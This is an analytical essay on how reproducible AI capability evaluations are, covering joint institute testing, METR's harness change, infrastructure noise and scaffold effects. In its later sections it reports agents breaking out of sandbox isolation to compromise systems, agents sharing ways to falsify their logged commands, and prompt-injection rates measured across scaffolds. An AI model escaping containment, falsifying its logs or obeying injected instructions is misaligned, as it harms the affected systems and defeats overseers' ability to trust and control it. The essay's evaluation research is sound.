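A regulator who needs a single score must also know whether another government's testers would get the same one. In October and November 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same open model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, and compared their results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), now NAAIMES, published the results as a pilot for later joint exercises. The three teams met weekly, documented their settings, and ran the model in two evaluation packages, Inspect and Moonshot. They knew that some of their benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but they were more interested in learning about joint testing than about Llama.

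### A bug and a choice

GSM8K is a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason in writing before it answered. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The institutes then shared their code and logs, read transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their programs picked the answer out of the model's text and how much text they let the model write. After joint debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

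Either difference can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. Suppose the model works out that three tickets cost 54 dollars and ends with "She pays $54 for all 3." A program that takes the last number in the text will read the answer as 3. If the program stops the model after 200 tokens and the solution needs 250, the text ends before the answer. Singapore's correction changed the score by about 83 of the 1,319 questions in the test set. The old score would be hard to defend, since GSM8K is supposed to measure whether a model can solve the problems.

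The institutes also got different results on SQuAD2.0, a benchmark of questions about passages of text. Some questions have no answer in the passage, and the institutes used the benchmark to see how readily the model makes one up. The F1 score gives partial credit when the model's answer shares words with the correct one.

| Institute | Worked examples | Written reasoning | Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
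| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed, tuned for this benchmark | 82.7 |

Here the teams had deliberately written different prompts to see how much the prompts mattered, so there was no mistake to fix. They reported the scores side by side with the settings and discussed giving each model a range of scores instead of a single score.

The best of the three scores to use depends on the purpose of the test. For a company that wants to know how often its customers will get invented answers, the score from the basic prompts is more useful, because customers don't tune their prompts for a benchmark. For someone who wants to know the best the model can do, 82.7 is more useful. Dangerous-capability tests usually have this second purpose, since an attacker can also spend time on prompts.

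What counts as a bug also depends on the test's purpose. An evaluator might deliberately set a low limit on a model's reasoning to measure how well it does with little reasoning. In a test of the model's best performance, the limit is too low if raising it improves the score. By the same standard, the basic SQuAD2.0 prompts would be a mistake in a test of best performance, although they were a reasonable choice in the pilot.

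### Proficiency testing

Laboratories that analyse blood or drinking water check one another in a similar way, called proficiency testing. An organiser sends every laboratory a portion of the same sample. Each laboratory analyses it with its usual method and reports a result without knowing what the others found. They share only the sample and have no reference program or reference method to copy. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers, and ISO 13528 covers the statistics.

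The organiser compares each result with an assigned value, the best available estimate of the truth. If the organiser made the sample by adding a weighed amount of a substance, the assigned value follows from the recipe. Otherwise it can come from a certified material, from one or more expert laboratories, or from the participants' own results. One of the scores in ISO 13528 divides the difference by its uncertainty:

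ζ = (x − X) / √(u_x² + u_X²)

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value, and u_x and u_X are their standard uncertainties. Suppose a blood sample has an assigned cholesterol value of 5.20 millimoles per litre, with an uncertainty of 0.05, and a laboratory reports 5.60 with an uncertainty of 0.10. Then ζ is 0.40/0.112, or about 3.6. By the usual convention, a ζ between −2 and 2 is acceptable, an absolute value between 2 and 3 is a warning, and one above 3 means the laboratory should look for a fault.

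The same calculation works for the GSM8K scores if we assume that each institute ran all 1,319 questions once, that the questions behave like independent draws, and that one institute's errors are independent of another's. With independent draws, a score p has a standard uncertainty of √(p(1 − p)/1319). This formula gives 0.6 points for the UK and 0.5 for the US, which match the uncertainties that the network published. The network published none for Singapore, for which the formula gives 0.8 points before debugging and 0.5 after. Since nobody had established a true value, the institutes can only be compared with one another.

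| Comparison | Difference in points | Combined uncertainty | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore before debugging, US | 6.5 | 0.98 | 6.7 |
| Singapore before debugging, UK | 4.9 | 1.03 | 4.8 |
| UK, US | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| Singapore after debugging, UK | 1.4 | 0.81 | 1.7 |
| Singapore after debugging, US | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.3 |

Singapore's first score is far outside the acceptable range, but its second is almost identical to the US score. The UK and the US remain right at the limit even after the debugging. The UK seems to have used different worked examples, which may be one reason, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

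The third assumption is doubtful because a badly worded question is likely to make the model answer wrongly in every institute's test. The UK recorded about 69 wrong answers and the US about 48. If all 48 were among the UK's 69, the normalised difference between the two results would be about 4.6, and it would almost certainly have a systematic cause. If the two sets had no questions in common, the normalised difference would be about 1.9. To find out how much the sets overlap, the institutes would have to compare their answers question by question, which is a good reason to keep the detailed records that Masters and Batzner and their colleagues propose.

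For SQuAD2.0, the published uncertainties are 0.4 points for the UK and 0.3 for the US, so the normalised difference between their scores is almost 19. That is nearly three times the largest value for GSM8K, even though the GSM8K gap came from faults and the SQuAD2.0 gap from a choice of prompts. A proficiency test can show that two laboratories disagree by more than chance would explain, but finding the cause requires reading the code and the transcripts.

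The choice of assigned value would also need care. The median of the three original GSM8K scores was the UK's 94.8%, which was lower than both the US score and Singapore's corrected score. If most harness faults lower scores, a consensus of laboratories will tend to be too low. For a dangerous-capability test, the highest genuine score would be a better assigned value.

### An open model as the common sample

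An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, has some advantages over a blood sample. Every laboratory can get an exact copy and confirm it with a hash. The copy doesn't spoil, so a laboratory can repeat the test years later after changing its harness.

But laboratories that receive the same parameters can still end up testing different samples. Llama-3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so many evaluators would compress it or pay a provider to run it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes lists compression and hosting among the small differences that can affect results. The organiser could prescribe the precision and the software that runs the model. It could also run the model itself and let every laboratory connect to it, but then the exercise would not reveal faults in the connection that each laboratory normally uses.

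NAAIMES's advice to compare early results with published scores is a rough version of this check, in which the published score replaces the assigned value. Unlike participants in a proficiency test, the evaluator knows that score beforehand and could adjust settings until its own result matches. An organiser could prevent this by writing new tasks and withholding the reference model's score until everyone has reported.

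The organiser could also supply an equivalent of the sample made to a recipe, by replacing the model with a small program that replays 1,000 prepared answers, 700 of them correct. The answers would cover every awkward format that real models are known to have used, and the right score would be exactly 70%. Such a program could have exposed a fault like the one in Singapore's answer extraction without a second laboratory. It could not test prompts or scaffolds, because its answers would be the same whatever the prompt.

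### Three institutes with one set-up

The network's third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) led the one on hacking. UK AISI, the European Union's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse them. The tests used two open models, which the report calls E and F, and two public benchmarks in which an agent must find a hidden string. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 that are mostly easier.

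Each institute used its own methods in the pilot, but this time all three started with the same set-up: ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a temperature of 0.7, and tools for running Python and terminal commands. The Cybench code and its agents came from CAISI, although the United States did not take part. Each institute then changed different settings while holding the rest constant. The results therefore show how sensitive the scores are to each setting, but they are much weaker evidence on whether three institutes working separately would have agreed.

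One group rewrote the agents' instructions. The first new version asked for more explicit reasoning, and the second asked for step-by-step reasoning and included a worked example. Neither helped. The average success rates on Intercode were:

| Model | Original prompt | More reasoning | Step by step with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 67.5% | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| F | 56.5% | 55.6% | 50.8% |

On Cybench, Model E's score fell from 10.5% to 9.0% and 10.0% with the two versions, and Model F's fell from 8.2% to 7.7% with the second. A statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect of the prompts. But it estimated one effect for each prompt across both models and both benchmarks, so it could have missed a drop for one model on one benchmark, such as Model F's 5.7-point drop on Intercode. The tuned prompt in the pilot raised scores by much more than these prompts lowered them.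 An evaluator can't assume that more elaborate instructions will bring out more of a model's ability.

Temperature affected only Model E, whose average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest temperature, 0.55, and the highest, 1.15. Seah and colleagues suggest that two other settings explain the difference. Model F's set-up discarded all but the 64 most probable next tokens and trimmed the unlikely end of that list as well, while Model E's allowed any token, so the same temperature permitted much more randomness in Model E. The key findings at the end of their report and the shorter account in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* both wrongly identify Model F as the sensitive one.

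Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but it solved almost no additional tasks when the limit was doubled to 5 million, because it tended to repeat plans that had already failed. Model F was more likely to give up, and reached the limit in only 19% of its failures. Seah and colleagues also estimated the scores for smaller limits without new runs, by counting a success only if the agent had used fewer tokens than the hypothetical limit. This method can identify a sufficient limit, provided that the agent would have worked in the same way under a smaller one.

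### Faults that every institute would share

The most troubling results concern "VM bugs", Seah and colleagues' term for faults in the virtual machines and files that the agents worked with. Each model made ten attempts at each of 79 Intercode tasks, or 790 in total. The researchers searched the transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and found signs of a fault in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's.

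Two tasks show how this happened. In Task 7, the agent had to download a file, but its machine could not find the website. Both models failed all ten attempts, though a researcher could open the file in an ordinary browser. The instructions for Task 79 named a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

A matching phrase doesn't prove that a fault caused the failure, and Seah and colleagues believe that a better agent could have found another way to solve these tasks. Still, the effect could be large. Model F's success rate of 56.5% means about 344 failures, and 40% of those is about 137. If all 137 had been successes, Model F would have scored about 74%. The same calculation for Model E gives about 72%, which would reverse the order of the two models. These figures are upper bounds and are approximate because the success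 rates come from runs at a different temperature.

The faults may have determined which tasks seemed hard. A language model that scanned the transcripts flagged failed internet connections in almost all of the roughly forty tasks that the agents usually failed, and in very few of the others. The counts alone don't show whether those tasks were hard because they needed the internet, or whether agents that were already stuck tried and failed to download extra tools.

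Seah and colleagues recommend considering whether to exclude tasks on which agents repeatedly encounter such faults and fail. An evaluator who excludes a task has to remove every attempt at it, including any successes, because removing only the failures would raise the score.

The researchers found the wrong file name by reading transcripts. Comparing scores would not have exposed it, because any institute that used the same task would have given its agents the same instructions. The maintainers of a reference harness would likewise need someone to read transcripts from every task, or a second team to rebuild a sample of tasks independently.

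### What a weaker model cannot reveal

A test setting that suits a reference model can still hold back a stronger one. In the hacking strand, for example, the limit of 2.5 million tokens was plenty for Models E and F, but UK AISI warns that it may not be enough for more capable models.

Other faults, such as a missing file, may ruin the reference model's score but hardly affect the score of a strong model that can work around them. Evaluators therefore can't use the size of the error in the reference score to correct other models' scores.

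Running the reference model also cannot show whether the sandbox works on tasks that the model never solves, because the model will score zero either way. Model E succeeded in only about a tenth of its Cybench attempts. To check such a task, the laboratory could run a script that carries out a known solution. This would show that the task is solvable and that the scorer detects success, but it would not test the scaffold.

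Organisers could replace the reference model whenever a better open one appears. That would narrow the gap but not eliminate it while the strongest models are closed or unreleased.

### Written practices in place of a program

The governments have so far published their lessons as written advice rather than building them into a common harness. In the United States the main text is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. CAISI published it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI. Its voluntary practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

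The draft does not appear to have become final. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and when the network published its own guidance in July, it still linked to the January version. In November the centre, now called CAISSI, turned to another subject: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

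Some commenters on AI 800-2 wanted stricter requirements. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, objects that the draft presents the number of attempts at each task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers wanted repeated attempts to be a basic requirement. Two models can have the same average score even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different ones each time. Results from the third joint exercise support the case for repeated attempts. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts and failed them in others, and Model E did so with 39, so in a single run chance would have decided the result on about half of the benchmark.

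UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its own guidance around a meeting in Seoul. The guidance builds on AI 800-2 and is written for outside evaluators. It says scoring must always be comparable but prompts and settings may vary, much as a codec standard fixes the decoder and leaves the encoder free.

The two joint exercises help explain the rule. If the institutes had used different scoring rules on SQuAD2.0 as well as different prompts, the 9.4-point gap between the UK and US results would have mixed two effects that couldn't be separated using the totals. Because they used the same scoring rule, the gap has to come from the model's outputs. Using identical settings to generate those outputs would not have been as fair, because at a temperature of 1.15, Model E would have looked much weaker than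 it was, while Model F would have been almost unaffected. However, NAAIMES wants prompts and settings held constant if the purpose is to compare prompts.

This division does not match the distinction between bugs and choices. Of the two causes of the GSM8K gap, answer extraction is part of scoring and the length limit is part of generation. A laboratory could follow the rule by using the required scorer and still set the length limit too low. To catch such errors, NAAIMES says evaluators should try different settings, record how each change affects the score, and keep full logs along with the model and code versions.

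When evaluators are free to adapt the prompt, one who tries fifty prompts and reports the best score may only have found the prompt that happens to suit those questions. NAAIMES therefore recommends splitting the tasks into separate sets. The evaluator looks closely at two to five tasks to see how the model behaves, uses 70–80% of the tasks to improve the prompts and settings, and keeps the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

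That works well for a benchmark with thousands of questions, but a hacking benchmark with 40 tasks would have only 8 to 12 left for the final score. If a model has a 0.3 chance of success at each of ten tasks and tries each once, the standard deviation of its score is about 14 percentage points, which is too large for deciding whether it has reached a threshold. Repeated attempts would reduce this but would not make up for the small variety of tasks. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb. Evaluators of agents would probably have to tune their prompts on a different benchmark.

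Comparable scores can also be consistently wrong. In the third exercise's strand on fraud and leaks, two language models judged whether agents had behaved safely, and people then checked their verdicts. UK AISI reports average disagreement rates of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the people. If every laboratory used the same one of these judges, their scores would be comparable but too favourable. NAAIMES asks evaluators to check such judges against human verdicts on a representative sample.

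Both documents give advice about how to work, so following them does not guarantee a particular result. An institute could follow the network's guidance on SQuAD2.0 and report either 73.3 or 82.7, depending on its stated purpose. An evaluator could fail a proficiency test, in which a laboratory would have to explain any score on the common sample that fell outside the accepted range. The network designed its joint exercises to study methods and set no pass mark for the institutes that took part.

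## Agent tests under different harnesses at METR and Anthropic

In January 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, replaced its evaluation harness and ran the same models on the same tasks under the old and new ones. This isolated the effect of the harness better than comparing the government institutes, which also differed in staff, computers and habits. The new harness changed some scores noticeably, but METR also changed its tasks at the same time, and that had a larger effect.

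### The time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% time horizon for each model. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model should complete half the time. It reflects how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates for the remaining tasks.

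METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 has a predicted 80% chance of success at a half-hour task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour task.

METR varies the scaffold by model. It tries each new model on a small development set, where it chooses a scaffold and repairs faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then makes several attempts at every task in a larger, separate set. Reviewers check runs that look like cheating before METR fits the curve.

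### From Vivaria to Inspect

METR built its old harness, Vivaria, in 2023, and replaced it with Inspect, UK AISI's open-source package. It also enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. To separate the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses, and three of them on the new tasks in both. The time horizons, in minutes, were:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
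|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not compared | not compared |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not compared | not compared |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose by a third on the old tasks, but METR found significant differences only for GPT-4o and o3, which both did better under Vivaria. The significance test compared success rates task by task, while the horizon is a point on a fitted curve and can shift a lot because of a few long tasks. METR concluded that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, but could not say what Vivaria's scaffold did better. o3's deficit under Inspect disappeared on the new tasks, so nobody could have used the first comparison to convert Vivaria scores into Inspect scores.

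All the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. METR acknowledges that this is weak reassurance, because the intervals mostly reflect the choice of tasks, and both harnesses ran the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's interval under Vivaria was 56 to 247 minutes, so a faulty harness could have halved the model's estimated time horizon and the new estimate would still have fallen within that range.

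With the harness unchanged, the new tasks raised o3's horizon from 94 to 116 minutes (23%) under Vivaria and from 78 to 119 minutes (53%) under Inspect. When METR changed the tasks and the harness together, its published estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the tasks and to chance. Its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A safety policy with a threshold in hours would therefore have to name the version of the task set as well as the harness.

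### An error in the analysis

The code that turns attempts into a horizon can also be wrong. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code fitted the curve with regularisation, a penalty on β² that made every curve slightly too shallow. METR considers this a mistake. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

A strong model solves most of the tasks in the set, so estimating its horizon requires extending the curve past most of the data. Suppose a model solves 70% of four-hour tasks. With the same transcripts and verdicts, a curve through that point falls to 50% at 9.3 hours if β is 1 and at 11.5 hours if β is 0.8.

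The corrected program can still give a better performance a lower score, even though the code matches its specification. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures at very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and without them the curve is steeper and crosses 50% sooner. METR also found that other reasonable curves would lower recent horizons by up to 35%.

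METR publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can recompute this step without running a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed it for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for people who had tried a task and failed, which raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant.

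Calculating the horizon from saved results is probably the easiest part of a harness to check against a reference, because the same results should always give the same horizon. Maintainers could publish a test vector, which is a file of results with the required answer. This would have detected a laboratory's program that calculated the horizon differently from METR's, but before March the required answer would have included METR's mistake.

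Other parts are becoming harder to automate. METR warned that its old tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an updated set of tests. The new set adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. A reference harness could include published instructions for such judges, but the judges would still have to decide whether each evaluation was useful.

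### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on tasks in a computer terminal. Each task runs in its own container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores did not match the benchmark's official leaderboard. Infrastructure errors caused up to 6% of tasks to fail, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model.

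The benchmark recommended an amount of memory and processing power for each task but did not specify how to enforce it. Container software has two settings, an amount it guarantees and a limit above which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so if a task's recommendation was 2 gigabytes, a momentary rise to 2.1 ended the attempt. The leaderboard's provider allowed such rises, so Anthropic had followed the written recommendation more strictly than the official set-up did. The provider's tolerance had become an unwritten rule of the test, as Bitcoin's database limit had become a rule of the network.

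Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six configurations, from strict limits to none, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | within chance variation of the baseline |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points above the baseline |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, and most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while successes rose by almost 4, so the agents were solving tasks that they could not solve before. On a statistical task, for example, some models start by installing a large collection of Python packages. With tight limits, the container runs out of memory before the model has written any of its solution. Other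 models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed with tight or generous limits.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the software repairs need less memory. Providing five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are known to match.

It recommends that benchmarks specify both settings for each task, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes and close enough that scores at the two settings differ only by chance. The hard ceiling is meant to prevent inflated scores, which makes sense for comparing coding models. In a test of dangerous capabilities, however, a success that needed more memory is still a real success, because an attacker can rent a larger machine. The maintainers of a reference harness should fix the guaranteed amount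 and require evaluators to report every killed container, but they should base the ceiling on what a plausible attacker could afford.

### How much the scaffold matters

Papers on agents often use "harness" to mean the scaffold, and sometimes the scaffold and sandbox together. Several papers in 2026 measured how much a model's score changes when only the scaffold changes, and their results were very different.

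*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR underestimates models' abilities because it does not run them in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. METR (2026) tested this by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

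METR thinks this is unsurprising, because these products usually work under human supervision. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user. METR also had to correct its scorer, which had rejected some right answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. Quadrupling the token limit for Claude Code barely changed the result.

Other tests show large effects. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on Terminal-Bench varies by 20 percentage points or more across scaffolds. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran six versions of a small model in four scaffolds on 500 software repairs. The average success rate was 2.1% in the worst scaffold and 9.3% in the best, a gap of 7.13 points. The gap between the best and worst versions of the model was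 only 0.91 points, but five of the versions were made by further training the sixth, so all six were likely to perform similarly.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) tested five models in 25 model-scaffold pairings on 107 medical tasks. The choice of model explained 58% of the variation in results and the scaffold 12%. Another 12% came from the interaction between them, meaning that some scaffolds suited some models better than others, and none was best for every model. The remaining 18% was variation between repeated runs.

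This result counts against a broad reading of *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, which argues that the scaffold often matters at least as much as the model, but only for long tasks and models of similar ability. Among the three main models in *MedicalHarness*, the scaffold had a larger effect than the model in one of the four groups of tasks. The more alike the models are, the more the scaffold decides their ranking. But the ranking hardly matters for a dangerous-capability threshold. A regulator needs to know how far one model's score can move, and 20 points is enough to cross most thresholds.

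### Measured unsafe behaviour

Scaffolds also change how often a model does harm. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 128 ordinary jobs in which a file, web page or message contained a hidden malicious instruction. They recorded how often the agent carried it out, with another language model as the judge. Four models worked in all three scaffolds:

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
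|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |

GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four in Nanobot and the second worst in OpenClaw, where attacks succeeded more than four times as often. It completed at least 92% of its users' tasks in every scaffold, so task failure does not explain its better safety in Nanobot. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the scaffold affects the safety of stronger coding models more than that of weaker ones, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

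The most extreme figure comes from an OpenAI test of how readily its models attack systems outside their task. OpenAI built the test after its models broke out of their isolation during internal hacking tests in July 2026 and compromised some of the company's research systems and some belonging to others. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) reports that the measured tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with a real product's scaffold and system prompt. The two changed together, so the figure doesn't show the effect of either alone. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which compared six models with and without three scaffolds, notes the same limit in its own estimates, since each scaffold came with its own prompts.

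A test of how a product will behave should use the product's own scaffold, safeguards and permissions, while a test of what the model can do should use whatever setup works best. Requiring the same scaffold for every test could easily be wrong for both purposes.

### A portable specification

Gertler and colleagues propose that everyone describe scaffolds in the same terms, even if they build them differently. They were motivated partly by a result in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on a benchmark in one scaffold and 12% in another. The benchmark has 50 tasks, so the model solved one task in the first scaffold and six in the second, a smaller difference than the sixfold gap suggests. Gertler and colleagues note that the two runs may have used different amounts of computing.

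Their specification divides the scaffold and sandbox into eight components: planning, context and memory, tools, standing instructions, the sandbox, permissions, checks and logs, and the management of running processes. For each release, a developer would have to describe all eight, name the exact versions of the software and model, and list what may change during use. Each run would also have records of the configuration at the start, any important change during the run, and the state at the end. The rollout cards of Masters and colleagues already preserve what happened in a run and how it was scored. The new proposal adds a fuller account of the system that produced the run.

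One mandatory field covers effective time and resource limits, so a completed record would have shown the difference between Anthropic's containers and the leaderboard's. It would have helped METR less, because a list of the differences between two scaffolds does not show which difference caused o3's 16-minute loss. Finding that out would require changing them one at a time.

The proposal acknowledges most of its practical weaknesses. Its evidence comes from coding agents, and companies may regard their scaffolds as trade secrets. Claude Code, which the proposal uses as an example, does not produce the three run records by itself.

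More seriously, an agent may alter its own scaffold without recording the change. After the July incident at OpenAI, an independent investigation found that agents had shared ways of making the logged commands differ from the ones they executed. About 7% of the transcripts it examined were false in places, always on a small scale. Gertler and colleagues therefore want logs to be stored where the agent can't write, and compared with independent observations of the system. A reference scorer would need its transcripts protected in the same way, because even a correct program can give a wrong verdict on a falsified transcript.

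### For and against a fixed scaffold

The strongest reason to require a single scaffold is that it makes scores comparable. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a software benchmark on which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold. Changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.5's score by about twice that much. If each developer had used its own scaffold, nobody could have told which model was better. A fixed scaffold also makes it possible to track progress over several years and stops a developer from choosing weak settings to keep a dangerous model below a threshold.

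The same paper describes a fixed scaffold as one of two valid designs. The other is a factorial test, in which evaluators run every model in every scaffold and report how much the model and the scaffold each contribute to the results. The factorial test takes far more runs, since five models and five scaffolds require 25 sets.

The objection to a fixed scaffold is that it may not suit the model being tested. On a small set of software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in a specialised scaffold and 34% in a general-purpose one. METR's preliminary results suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so using either scaffold for both would have put one company's model at a disadvantage. Faults in a shared scaffold also affect every laboratory that uses it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes how researchers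 at Transluce improved results on a hacking test by 10% just by installing Python packages missing from the default scaffold.

Such an error in a product comparison ranks one model too low. In a danger test, it may lead a company to release a model that can carry out attacks it did not perform during testing. Overestimating a model's ability is harder, since a genuine success proves the ability. But a success can still lead to unnecessary restrictions if only a well-funded laboratory could build the scaffold.

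Letting developers use their own scaffolds does not reliably solve the problem. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran several models on 570 cases in Inspect and in the scaffold associated with each model's family. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its family's scaffold than in Inspect, but GLM scored 6.8 points lower. For Claude, GPT and Qwen, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

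### A reference score as a minimum

These results support combining a minimum standard, like the one the IETF guidelines suggested for Opus encoders, with MLPerf's separate closed and open results. Each laboratory would have to run the test once with the reference scaffold, then match or exceed that score with its own scaffold, allowing for chance. The higher of the two scores would count.

With Inspect as the reference, the rule would have given sensible results in both clear cases in *From Evidence to Action*. An evaluator who had tested GLM only in its own scaffold would have fallen short of the reference and had to investigate. DeepSeek's own scaffold would have passed, and its higher score would have counted.

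In case one reference scaffold suits a new model badly, the maintainers could publish two or three that work differently, such as METR's simple loop and its committee of advisers and raters, and take the best result. Taking the best result biases the reference score slightly upward. Suppose three scaffolds are equally good and a model's true success rate on the forty invented hacking tasks is 30% with each. With ten attempts at every task, each score has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, and the highest of the three will average about 32%. A laboratory with an equally good scaffold would therefore score about two points below the reference on average. The maintainers could correct this by running the winning scaffold again and setting the minimum from the new runs alone.

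Similar total scores can also hide differences in which tasks a model solves. In *From Evidence to Action*, Qwen had similar overall results in its own scaffold and in Inspect, but the outcomes differed on 134 of the 570 cases. Counting success as at least two of three attempts, the model succeeded only in its own scaffold on 75 cases and only in Inspect on 59. Some of these differences are due to chance, since the result on a borderline case can change when the test is repeated. But a laboratory's agent could match the reference total without ever succeeding at one kind of attack. The rule should therefore also require an explanation for each task that the model solves reliably in the reference scaffold and fails in the laboratory's own.

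The rule leaves open how much effort a laboratory should make above the minimum. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines whether developers' elicitation is thorough enough to match what attackers might do. In one framework it quotes, the developer promises to train further on the dangerous skill, use teams of agents, and add whichever tools improve performance most, with resources scaled to those of the attackers in question. No published scaffold can replace all of these measures, and a laboratory that did only the minimum would fall short of them.

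When METR judged the risk from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low, it considered its own score, the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's assertions about the model's expected capabilities, its training and how well the tests had brought out its abilities. A reference run could check part of the last assertion by showing whether a standard scaffold gets more out of the model than OpenAI's tests did.

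## Public and secret test sets: what a reference could release

A laboratory has to run its own scaffold and a reference scaffold on the same tasks to compare them, so the maintainers of a reference harness must decide who may see the tasks. Existing programmes publish all, some or none of their tasks.

### Public tests

Cybench, the set of 40 hacking tasks that government institutes used in their third joint exercise, is fully public. Google DeepMind has also released some of its dangerous-capability tests, including hacking challenges. Anyone can download such a test, read the scorer's code, try the tasks by hand and run them on any available model, so outsiders can find faults like the wrong file name in Intercode.

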